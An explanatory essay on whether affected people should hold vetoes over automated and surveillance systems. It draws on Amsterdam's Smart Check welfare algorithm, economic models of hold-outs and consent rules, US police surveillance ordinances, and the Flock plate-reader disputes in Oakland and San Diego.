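# Veto Rights for People Affected by Automated Decisions, and What Such Vetoes Do in Practice

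## What a veto by affected people is, and how to judge its effects

A veto by affected people is a legal power to stop a decision, held by people who will bear its consequences but do not make it. Such powers exist in a few areas of public life. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can block some workplace software. Aboriginal landowners in Australia's Northern Territory can refuse mineral exploration on their land, and Finnish and Swedish municipalities can refuse to host a nuclear waste repository. A few writers want to extend the idea to artificial intelligence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) would give surveilled communities binding authority over surveillance systems, and *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) would let tenant councils veto some of the software that screens tenants or allocates repairs.

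In Amsterdam, people on welfare objected to an automated system but had no power to veto it. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for closer review, a job caseworkers had done until then. The software scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

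In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory board of benefit recipients and their advocates. Such a board can review a proposal and make recommendations, but it cannot block the proposal. After two more meetings, the board wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, the developers responded by dropping age and some other variables, and the city then went ahead with the experiment.

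The elected city council had the power to stop the model, but its members heard of the live trial only in March 2023, the month the city had set for its start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, told the reporters that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, also had that power, and he stopped the model in November 2023, after a trial on nearly 1,600 applications. Accounts of that trial differ. According to the city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to beat the old method and raised fewer false alarms, and a check for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, using totals that the city computed and provided, found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations, hardly improved their targeting, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. Lighthouse's version is easier to trust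 because it published its data and code.

### Information, consultation, advice, consent

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the dealings between city halls and poor neighbourhoods into eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the result. She counted the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

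Informing means telling people what is coming. Consultation adds a duty to hear them, but the decision-maker may still go against their wishes. On the placation rung, residents get seats on a board and may advise as much as they like, but officials keep the right to decide. The Participation Council was on this rung. Amsterdam's elected council was for a time on the informing rung, an example of how little use formal power over a project is to people who learn of it late.

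A veto first appears on the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation. In Philadelphia, under a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods called Model Cities, a residents' federation named the Area Wide Council won the right to hold back any plan until officials had resolved its objections through negotiation. Federal law gave the city council a final veto, so residents could stop a plan but could not guarantee that one was adopted. In general, a veto is a legally binding power to stop a proposal, and it does not let its holder start anything. Arnstein's top rung gives residents more than a veto, because they run the programme themselves.

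Where the law requires consent, the veto applies by default, and nothing happens until the holder agrees. A bare right of objection lets the project proceed until the holder objects. The default therefore decides what happens to people who don't respond because they are busy, badly informed or hard to reach.

Most participation in AI gives people little or no power over decisions. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted people only on narrow details of implementation. In *Power to the People*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn that participation can hide an unequal relationship without changing it. Their oldest example is British colonial rule in Africa, where administrators claimed legitimacy by governing through local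 chiefs.

### What to ask about any veto

Two arrangements that both go by the name of veto can work quite differently. Five questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Who holds it? The legal definition of the holder can leave out people who bear the harm. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam stated that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making, because employees made the final decision. A right to refuse automated decisions might therefore never have reached the applicants whom Smart Check scored.
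2. Does each holder act alone, or do the holders act as a body? A person who refuses to let software judge her own case usually exempts only herself. A landowner in the middle of a proposed mine stops the mine for everyone. A council or a vote can also stop it for everyone, including members who wanted it.
3. At what stage does the power apply? Refusal is cheap before design begins and expensive once a system is running. Software also changes after launch, through new data and updates, so a single early consent may cover a system that no longer exists.
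4. What does silence mean? Some American cities have a "20 per cent protest rule" for exceptions to zoning, the local law on land use: a fifth of the nearby property owners can object. As *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, points out, four-fifths must then consent "implicitly or explicitly". An owner who never opens the letter has consented.
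5. Can anyone set the refusal aside? An override lets a higher authority do so. A deadlock rule, such as binding arbitration, hands the dispute to someone else when the parties cannot agree. With either in place, the holder bargains in the knowledge that refusal may not be final.

### The economic case, both ways

Two ways to protect people from a project are to give them a veto and to pay them for the damage. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers the standard account of this choice. They begin with an entitlement, which is the law's decision to favor, for instance, residents' right to breathe clean air over a factory's right to pollute it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, which "gives the seller a veto". Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price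 that a court or agency sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. If an entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it at all. All three rules can apply to the same house. Its owner can turn down a private buyer, must accept the state's price when the state takes the land for public use, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

In these terms the Participation Council's objection had no protection. Amsterdam needed neither the board's agreement nor a payment to proceed.

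The argument for a property rule is that only the holder knows what the loss is worth to them. Calabresi and Melamed imagine an owner, Taney, who says his land is worth $12,000 to him after his neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be attached to the place. A court can't tell which, so if it awards the market price, it will sometimes take land for less than the owner would have accepted.

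The argument against a veto is that its holder can become a hold-out, someone who withholds consent to extract more than the harm they would suffer. Calabresi and Melamed's example is a tract called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in 1,000 parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park on the site. The park is worth $10 million and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a sale could leave everyone better off. But each owner can guess that there is a $2 million surplus and demand a share of it. If the average demand passes $10,000, the park won't be built. An outsider can't distinguish an owner who is holding out from one who loves the land, because both name a high price.

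Buchanan and Tullock treat the same conflict as a question of how many people must agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine a person choosing a decision rule before she knows which side of future decisions she will be on. The rule sets n, the number of people who must agree before a group of N can act. External costs, C(n), are what she expects to lose when others decide against her interests. They fall as n rises and reach zero at n = N, because she will not consent to her own loss. Decision costs, D(n), are the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise with n. She picks the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n).

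D(n) rises steeply as n approaches N. When a bare majority is enough, the others can replace a member who asks too much. Under unanimity they can't, so each person has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent. Buchanan and Tullock also count the deals that never happen as a cost, and think this could push the total towards infinity in a large group.

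Buchanan and Tullock accept that requiring unanimity can be sensible. Where a collective decision could do someone severe damage, as when it changes established property rights, C(n), the harm a person expects from others' decisions, stays high until nearly everyone must agree. A sensible person might then accept slow and expensive bargaining, or prefer that the group not act at all. This is the best theoretical support for a veto, but its strength depends on how grave the possible harm is and how few people would bear it. The model's assumption that people choose a rule without knowing where they will stand does not carry over to the neighbours of a proposed waste site, who know exactly and can be expected to bargain accordingly.

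### The argument in numbers

Suppose a project is worth 100 to its developer but does 12 worth of harm to each of ten groups, for a total of 120. Without vetoes or a duty to pay for the harm, the developer builds it anyway and gains 100. If each group has a veto, the developer must pay each one at least 12 for its consent. That comes to more than the project is worth, so the developer gives up, and no official has to measure the harm.

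Now suppose the harm is 5 to each group, or 50 in all. The project should go ahead, with a surplus of 50 to share. Say nine groups have signed for 5 each, payable only if building starts. That commits 45 and leaves the developer with 55 to gain from the last signature. The tenth group can demand up to 55, eleven times its harm, which would cover the harm and take the whole surplus. (If the developer had paid the nine in advance with no refund, the tenth could ask for almost 100, since the 45 would be gone either way.) Every group can see the advantage of signing last, so none hurries to sign. And if all ten ask for just 11 each, the total of 110 exceeds the 100 the developer stands to gain, so the project doesn't go ahead even though it could have benefited everyone.

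A liability rule avoids the hold-out problem. If an agency sets the price at 5 per group, the developer pays 50 and builds. But the outcome now depends on how accurately the agency estimates the harm. Suppose the true harm is again 12 per group and the agency assesses it at 8. The developer pays 80, keeps 20 and builds, while the groups lose 120, receive 80 and are 40 worse off.

Majority voting fails in a different way, by approving projects that do more harm than they are worth. Suppose nine groups would each suffer a harm of 2 and a tenth would suffer a harm of 90, and the developer offers each group 5. The nine vote yes because each comes out 3 ahead, so the project passes by nine votes to one, even though the tenth group loses 85 and the total harm of 108 exceeds the project's worth. The tenth group's loss is what Buchanan and Tullock mean by an external cost.

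When many people hold vetoes, they can block a good project even if nobody is greedy. If twenty holders decide independently and each consents with probability 0.95, the chance that all twenty consent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With ten holders the chance is 60%, and with fifty it is 8%. For a 90% chance of approval with twenty holders, each would have to consent with a probability of about 99.5%. Relaxing the rule is much more effective than persuading people. If at least sixteen of the twenty must consent, rather than all of them, the chance of approval is above 99%.

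Real holders do not decide independently. Neighbours talk and follow the same leaders, so refusals tend to cluster, and the true chance of unanimous consent is probably between 36% and the 95% for a single holder. The probability of consent can also change. O’Hare (2011), in *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition*, a paper for a US federal commission on nuclear waste, argues that a local veto can make a risky facility more acceptable, much as knowing where the fire extinguisher is makes people less afraid of fire. He adds that control can become a burden, because residents who must monitor a risk are repeatedly reminded of it.

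O'Hare also reviews evidence against the assumption, used in all the calculations above, that each harm has a price. Offers of compensation can lower support for a nuclear waste site because residents see the money as a bribe. Some people will not take money to give up a veto, and the law may forbid such payments. A veto that is not for sale prevents people from holding out for money, but it also prevents bargains that would have left everyone better off.

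### Why the effects are hard to measure

Comparing projects that faced a veto with projects that did not would be misleading, because vetoes tend to appear where people are already angry. By Arnstein's count, only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced it. If projects in those 15 cities later ran late, the anger would explain the delay as well as the veto would.

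Counting refusals is no better, because a threat can change the outcome before anyone refuses. Philadelphia's officials brought an application of more than 400 pages to a hastily called meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. A community spokesman threatened a neighbourhood protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to review the text. The officials agreed, and residents used the time to write their own section on citizen participation, which the city submitted word for word. The Area Wide Council gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month and its veto, none of which would show up in a count of refusals. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that an unused veto is effective, when the people who hold it may lack the time, lawyers or information to use it.

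A veto can also prevent the test that would show whether it was justified. Suppose Amsterdam's Participation Council had held a veto and used it just before the live trial. The last evidence on record would have been internal tests, which showed a 20% gain in accuracy and equal rates of wrongful flags for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The refusal would have looked like a serious mistake. The trial went ahead only because the objectors could not prevent it, and its results made them look right.

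Stopping an automated system leaves people subject to another process. When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that cancelling it was "a decision to go back to the analog process". A blocked project should be compared with whatever the affected people live under instead, which researchers seldom study as carefully. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

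"Blocked" can mean that a project is stopped for good, delayed or moved. Whether stopping it is a loss depends on the project. O'Hare does not use the label NIMBY ("not in my back yard") when a facility's total costs exceed its benefits, because he sees that as opposition to a bad idea. In the example with harms of 5, a five-year delay at an interest rate of 10% reduces the present value of the surplus from 50 to 31. If the ten groups instead send the project to a place where ten others would each suffer 12 and none has a veto, the outcome looks like a success at the first site, but the overall result changes from a gain of 50 to a loss of 20.

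Advocates of vetoes hope they will lead to better projects, and O'Hare notes that neighbours may oppose a first proposal to get a different second one. Suppose the developer in the example with harms of 12 can spend 10 on a redesign that cuts each group's harm to 7. The project is now worth 90 and does 70 of harm, which leaves 20 to share, so all ten groups might sign. Without the vetoes, the developer had no reason to spend the 10. But advice sometimes achieves as much. Amsterdam's developers removed age from Smart Check at the urging of a board that had no power to stop them. An improvement therefore counts in favour of a veto only if the developer would have ignored the same request as advice.

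## City ordinances on police surveillance in the United States

More than 20 American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, and nearly all of these require the police to get the elected council's approval before buying or using surveillance technology. Residents can read the police department's plans, speak at a hearing and, in a few cities, sit on an advisory board, but they can't stop a purchase themselves because the veto belongs to the council. Their influence depends on how willing the council is to use its veto for them.

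### Where the ordinances came from

In 2013 people in Oakland, California, learned that their city was building a $10.9 million Domain Awareness Center. The project had begun as a federally funded scheme to protect the port, but by then city staff planned to link more than 700 cameras across Oakland with gunshot sensors and automatic licence plate readers, which alert police to matches. Southerland reports in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* that internal messages showed staff cared more about watching protests than about reducing crime. Residents formed a coalition and lobbied for months. In 2014 the council limited the system to the port and the airport, and barred it from using facial recognition or plate readers.

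The council did not need a new law to do that, but it had lacked early notice, much as Amsterdam's council did with Smart Check. City staff had worked on the project from 2008 to 2013 before it came to a public hearing, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), an advocacy fact sheet in the records of Portland, Oregon. Such secrecy was common. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, notes that federal grants for police equipment usually bypass local politicians and that manufacturers often make police sign non-disclosure agreements.

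Seattle passed the first ordinance in 2013, after activists discovered that the police had acquired two drones and a wireless network that could track phones. The ordinance worked badly, and in 2014 the police bought Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media, without telling the council. The purchase did not become public until 2016. In June 2016, Santa Clara County in California adopted a fuller ordinance. That September, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began a campaign in eleven cities called Community Control Over Police Surveillance, with a model bill for councils to adapt. Seattle rewrote its law in 2017, Oakland and Berkeley passed theirs in 2018, and San Francisco followed in 2019.

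### The procedure, step by step

The current version of the ACLU's model bill (2021) requires council approval before a city department applies for a grant to pay for new surveillance technology or borrows such technology. The procedure then has six steps, the third of which exists only in some cities.

1. The police write an impact report. It describes how the technology works, how they will use it, what it could do to people's civil rights and how they will limit the damage.
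2. They also write a use policy, which binds them. It sets out the permitted uses, how long the police keep the data and who else can see it.
3. An advisory body reviews both documents. In Oakland this is the Privacy Advisory Commission, which votes on whether to recommend the proposal to the council.
4. The council holds a public hearing and votes. Under the model bill it may approve a technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and no community will suffer a disparate impact.
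5. Each year the police report on where they used the technology, with whom they shared data, what it cost and who complained. The council can then change the policy or end the use.
6. If the city breaks these rules, residents can ask a court to enforce them.

No city copied the entire bill. Seattle's ordinance sets no standard for the council's decision. New York's requires the police to publish policies and reports but gives the council no vote on purchases. Palo Alto's bars residents from suing.

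The most important change concerns what happens when the council does not act. The police normally cannot buy new equipment until the council approves it. Under the model bill, they must also stop using equipment they already have if the council has not approved it within 180 days after they submit their documents. Southerland, a law professor who studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, found no such rule in any of the four. San Francisco's police listed 44 technologies, and by early 2022, more than two and a half years after the ordinance passed, only two of them had a policy. The police could keep using the rest, so delay, the usual complaint against vetoes, worked in their favour.

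The police also draft the rules that govern them, whereas in federal regulation, as Fidler notes, the agency writes the rules for those it regulates. The city council mostly accepts, amends or rejects the police draft, so negotiations start from terms the police chose.

Residents' formal role is weaker still. Southerland chose these four cities because they were the only ones with an independent advisory body like the one in the model bill, though San Francisco's was hardly independent, since seven of its eight members were city officials. Seattle's working group reserves at least five of its seven seats for organizations that represent heavily surveilled communities, but when Southerland wrote, it had only four members, all unpaid. All four city councils can ignore their advisory body's advice without giving a reason.

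### What the evaluations measured

Fidler compared the terms of all 14 ordinances in force by August 2020. Thirteen required approval for both acquiring and using new technology. Ten extended the approval requirement to federal funding and to gifts or loans of equipment. Nine let residents sue, but five of those required that the city first get notice and time to correct the violation. The right to sue was often the most disputed clause when councils debated the bills.

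Fidler also searched public records for signs that anyone was applying the laws. In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, she counted seven active places and four inactive ones. Two laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify what Nashville was doing. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, with approvals, revised policies and annual reports. One of the inactive places was Somerville, Massachusetts, where the mayor had imposed similar rules by executive order in 2017. The inactive places tended to be small, and Fidler suggests that their police may have bought nothing that needed review. Her measure can't distinguish those police from ones who bought equipment without disclosing it. The standard for "active" was also low, since San Francisco met it when it had only produced reports.

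*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), a report for the New York campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), compared 15 ordinances and looked at early compliance in Oakland, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and the Bay Area's BART rail system. All three were following the procedure. Cambridge's second annual report covered more than 40 technologies in 62 pages, and councillors used it to ask for more information, including how many gunshots residents had reported but the city's sensors had missed. DeGroff and Cahn found that some departments elsewhere submitted boilerplate. A law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, also compared the ordinances, but a comparison of legal terms can't show how often councils refuse approval.

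Southerland, who openly opposed police surveillance, used hearings, minutes, official reports and interviews to study whether the laws could help end it. He found two benefits, disclosure and an occasional ban, but he also found that advisory bodies had little power and too much to read. For example, Seattle's policy document for license plate readers on patrol cars was 353 pages long.

None of these studies includes a national count of approvals, refusals, amendments and withdrawals, and there seems to be none elsewhere. The closest is the fact sheet from Portland's records, which covers seven Californian jurisdictions up to January 2022. Their governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal, sent several back for more work, and never ordered anyone to stop using existing equipment. They usually approved proposals after several amendments. Santa Clara County's policies covered more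 than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions had about ten policies each. If each type of technology in Santa Clara County and each policy elsewhere represents one decision, there were very roughly 190 decisions and one refusal.

The fact sheet was written to persuade Portland to pass its own ordinance, and it uses the low number of refusals to reassure readers that the process doesn't obstruct city departments. A critic could use the same number to argue that the process is a formality. Like any count of refusals, it leaves out the requests that police never made, and Southerland accepts that in many cases nobody will ever know whether the law was the reason they didn't make them.

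### How proposals ended

By September 2021, Seattle's city council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. The longest debate was over license plate readers, which recorded about 37,000 plates in a day. In April 2019, the working group asked the council to limit searches to criminal investigations and to cut the time police could keep the data from 90 days to 45. The policy the council approved in early 2021 restricted searches to specific criminal investigations but kept the 90-day limit. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, a member of the working group, told Southerland that the council often did not accept the group's recommendations.

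In Nashville, opponents delayed police use of license plate readers by about a year. A 2017 ordinance requires a council vote on some surveillance technologies, which gave immigrant-rights and racial-justice groups a way into the debate when a council member proposed the readers with police support. The council shelved the bill in April 2021 and postponed another vote in September. The city's police oversight board opposed the proposal in December, but the council approved a trial early in 2022.

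A proposal in Oakland would have given the Chamber of Commerce $75,000 to put cameras on private property in Chinatown and share the footage with police. The Privacy Advisory Commission had no power to block the grant but made clear that it could not recommend it. The proposal was withdrawn, and the money went to street lighting instead.

Oakland's commission also won changes. While reviewing a crime-analysis tool, its members found that it included predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crime. They proposed banning predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and the council adopted both bans. The council let the police have drones, but only models limited to the functions in the use policy, and it did not allow city money to be spent on them.

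Oakland's commission and Seattle's working group could only advise, but Oakland's commission seems to have had more influence. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, said the council had unanimously approved every recommendation the commission made. Anyone proposing a technology there therefore had reason to treat the commission's objection as a likely refusal. An advisory body's objection can work like a veto in this way, but only while the council keeps following its advice.

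### Ways round the law

All four of Southerland's cities let departments skip the procedure in an emergency. EFF, a digital-rights group, wants such exemptions written narrowly so that they don't become a routine way to avoid the procedure. Seattle's first ordinance, for example, had a broad exemption that let police temporarily use unapproved equipment whenever they had reasonable suspicion. In 2020 Oakland's commission questioned a police report on emergency drone flights because the report seemed to describe violations of the ordinance.

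The ordinances' definitions of surveillance technology leave other gaps. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing in One Post* describes how hard it is to write a definition broad enough to cover future inventions and narrow enough to apply. Seattle's 2013 definition concentrated on hardware, which left a gap for software such as Geofeedia.

Cities have a harder time controlling joint work with federal agencies. San Diego's ordinance exempted local officers assigned to federal task forces. In 2017, by contrast, Oakland gave its commission oversight of cooperation with federal surveillance. Two years later, the commission rejected the annual report on that cooperation as not transparent enough.

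Police can also get the results of surveillance without owning the equipment. Of the 13 facial recognition bans that DeGroff and Cahn compared, seven made an exception for information from third parties, often on condition that the police had not asked for it. DeGroff and Cahn warned that private cameras could lead police to use facial recognition more than they did before the bans. In New Orleans, a privately run camera network later sent officers automatic facial recognition alerts about wanted people, until the police chief paused the alerts in 2025.

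Police sometimes violate the ordinances. In Seattle, a detective used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, without approval and received a reprimand. In Oakland, the police failed to audit their plate readers or give the council annual reports on them. In February 2021, the commission recommended that the police stop using the readers for two years. Its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city that year, also alleging that police had flown drones without reporting it and had broken the rules by sharing data with federal agencies. The police kept using the readers during the case, and the councils of Oakland and San Diego considered plate readers again in 2025 and 2026. The right to sue gives residents more power than an advisory role does, but lawsuits take time, and the surveillance continues while they are pending.

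### Rollback

A surveillance ordinance is ordinary city law, so a later majority can weaken it. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. The supervisors, who are the city's council, used to decide before the police had spent anything or come to rely on the tool. Now they may have to take away a tool the police already use. The fact sheet found no case of that in California up to 2022.

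San Diego's council first approved the city's surveillance ordinance unanimously in 2020, but the city then had to negotiate with its employees' unions, and the law took effect only in 2022. In 2024 the council amended it so that fewer technologies need review.

The New Orleans city council considered a full approval procedure in 2020, but dropped that part and banned facial recognition, predictive policing and two other kinds of surveillance. In 2022 it relaxed the ban to let police use facial recognition when investigating violent crime. The people most likely to be surveilled may be a minority of voters, and neither a council's veto nor a ban protects them once the majority is more worried about crime.

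### Rubber stamp or useful disclosure

Some of the sharpest critics of the ordinances want police surveillance abolished. Hamid Khan and Pete White, in Vice's *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, argue that the ordinances treat surveillance as "an acceptable project that sometimes tips into excess". On this view, the procedure does harm because the police can answer any later complaint by saying that the community has already reviewed the technology. Southerland takes the objection seriously and cites as a precedent the federal court that reviews applications for foreign intelligence surveillance, which approved 99.97% of them between 1979 and 2012.

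The comparison is only partly fair, because that court sits in secret and hears only the government, whereas a council debates in public and opponents can speak. But few people take part. Seattle's reviews drew an average of nine public commenters per technology, of whom 11%, or about one person, were Black. The city's own assessment found that most participants were white and lived in neighbourhoods where heavy surveillance was not a concern. Berkeley's police review commission approved all four technologies it reviewed and left little record of objections. One change it recommended, to the rules on body cameras, would have made officers record more.

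Defenders of the ordinances can point to information the public would not otherwise have had. A member of Seattle's working group learned through the ordinance that the transport department was tracking phones and cars by their Wi-Fi signals. Fidler's best example concerns a device that locates phones by imitating a phone mast. Oakland's annual report showed that police used theirs three times in 2017, always in homicide cases. Getting comparable records from Baltimore took a long fight under freedom of information law. The records for 2014 filled more than 30 pages, and only about 14% of the uses related to homicide. The comparison is good evidence that the ordinance made the conduct of Oakland's police easier to check, but weak evidence that it restrained them, because the cities differ in many ways, as Fidler says.

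There is also reasonable evidence that the ordinances lead to narrower policies, since amendments are the most common result in California and some of them, like Oakland's limits on drones, restrict what police can do. There is much less evidence that the ordinances stop technologies that the police strongly want. City officials who praise the process tend to confirm this. Michael Ford, a manager in Oakland's transport department, said that the commission's endorsement helped his proposals "sail through the City Council". Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, said, "So far council has approved most of what we've asked for". In his view, the real goal was disclosure, and the police had met it.

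## Licence plate readers in Oakland and San Diego, 2025 to 2026

Oakland and San Diego both had disputes over automatic licence plate readers from Flock Safety, a company that says more than 5,000 American communities use its technology. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission had influence because people expected the city council to follow its advice, but in December 2025 the council went against that advice and approved a larger police camera network. San Diego's council had overruled its own advisory board a week earlier, then ended the programme eleven months later.

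### What the cameras record and who can search it

A Flock camera records every vehicle that passes it. Software reads the plate, notes the make, model, colour and marks such as bumper stickers, and stores all this in a searchable database, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026). (PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras, reposts local news. This article came from the San Diego Union-Tribune.)

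The Oaklandside's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* describes two ways police use the database. The system alerts them when a plate matches a stolen or wanted vehicle, and officers can later look up where a vehicle has been. The alerts would still work if the system deleted every plate that didn't match, but the later searches require a record of every plate, which can show where a driver works, shops or worships.

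Agencies can also search one another's records, so a city's rules for its own police don't fully determine who sees the data. By 2025 many residents feared that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) would use the data to find people to deport. A 2015 California law forbids police from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. In October 2025 the state's attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, alleging that it had shared its data with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

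Data can also leave a city without its knowledge. A memo from the City of Berkeley (2026) cites an Illinois audit, which found that Flock had broken state law by letting US border officials search Illinois data. In San Diego, a configuration error let other Californian agencies search the city's database when the system was new. Tamrat, writing in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, reports that the breach lasted from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024.

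### Oakland: a refusal that lasted four weeks

Oakland already had about 290 readers in 2025 when its police asked for 40 video cameras that could turn and zoom, and for permission to connect hundreds of privately owned cameras to Flock's software. The private feeds required a new use policy, and in October the commission voted 4-2 to recommend that the council reject it. Commissioners had learned that other agencies had searched Oakland's plate data on behalf of federal law enforcement. In a coalition letter, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) cited audit logs as evidence that some of the data had gone to ICE.

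The $2.25 million contract came before the council's public safety committee on 18 November. More than 100 people signed up to speak, the vast majority against it, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The committee's 2-2 tie stopped the contract there.

That month Secure Justice also sued the city. The group is run by Brian Hofer, who was still listed as a member of the commission in September. An earlier suit ended in early 2024 with a settlement in which the police agreed to follow their own rules. Secure Justice now alleges that the police broke that settlement and that access logs show millions of searches by outside agencies, according to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*. It wants the court to ban the readers and make the city seek competing bids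 for surveillance contracts (Davis Vanguard, *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers*, 2025).

The committee that handles the council's agenda sent the contract to the full council instead of back to the committee that had tied, and the council approved it 7-1 on 16 December. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in November, proposed amendments with Charlene Wang, who had voted yes. Brown then voted for the contract, and Carroll Fife cast the only vote against it.

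The amendments mostly limit who else can see the data. Flock may not include Oakland's data in national or multi-state searches, and Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras* reports a maximum penalty of $200,000, about 9% of the contract's value. According to Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*, the city may not share data with immigration authorities, or with other states investigating reproductive or gender-related care. Any new sharing arrangement needs two approvals, and the city must invite competing bids within 18 months. Independent auditors will check compliance five times in two years, according to Piedmont Exedra, or every quarter, according to Particle.news.

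Opponents won a four-week delay and tighter rules on sharing but did not stop the police from getting the new cameras and the private feeds. The rules probably helped produce the large majority. Brown switched sides after proposing some of them, and another council member, Ramachandran, a self-described sceptic of Flock, cited the city's safeguards as a reason to accept the expansion.

Residents also disagreed among themselves. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) names Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, among the contract's supporters. Flock had an obvious interest in publicizing their support, but they too live with both the crime and the cameras. If Oakland had given "the community" a veto, someone would have had to decide which of these groups held it.

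### San Diego: approval and reversal

San Diego had already had one dispute over streetlight cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on "smart" streetlights meant to monitor traffic and parking. Police began using footage from the 3,000 lights in 2018, residents objected, and by late summer 2020 the cameras were off. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), another Union-Tribune article, traces the TRUST SD Coalition of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups to the campaign against those streetlights.

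In September 2023 San Diego signed a new streetlight camera contract with Ubicquia without competitive bidding. Flock supplied plate readers for the 500 cameras under an addendum to that contract.

The city's Privacy Advisory Board reviewed the readers in 2025. In San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), dated 5 November, it called on the council to stop using them until the police had done four things:

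- obtained a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and had no undisclosed sharing or breaches;
- arranged regular reviews of Flock's security by someone qualified to do them;
- summarized residents' complaints and answered them;
- put in writing which tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department.

The board wanted the statement because it saw no practical way to check independently who had seen the data. The city's logs probably covered only its own part of Flock's system, not the wider Amazon servers the system ran on.

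Another version of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's memo, with the same date, recommended approving the readers on condition that the police make the changes. The board amended its report at the meeting and then unanimously adopted the call to stop using them. The main difference is that the cameras would probably have kept running during the changes under a conditional approval, while the adopted wording would have kept them off until the police finished.

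The council went against the board and approved the readers. Its public safety committee voted 4-0 on 12 November to reauthorize all 54 police surveillance technologies. On 9 December, after nearly six hours of comment and debate, the full council approved 52 of the 54 policies unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6-2 and the plate readers by 5-3. Most of the hundreds of speakers opposed the readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*. KPBS lists the ninth member, Jennifer Campbell, as absent, while Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) reports that she abstained.

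Members disagreed mainly about whether written rules could keep the data from the federal government. Marni von Wilpert noted that a federal agency with a warrant would still need a California warrant. Raul Campillo said that the policy protected people's data better than their own phones did. Sean Elo-Rivera replied that it was dangerous to tell people they were safe "when we can't actually make that promise". Even some who were willing to keep the readers had doubts about the vendor. The next day the council's president and president pro tem, LaCava and Lee (2025), asked the police in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* to look into other suppliers.

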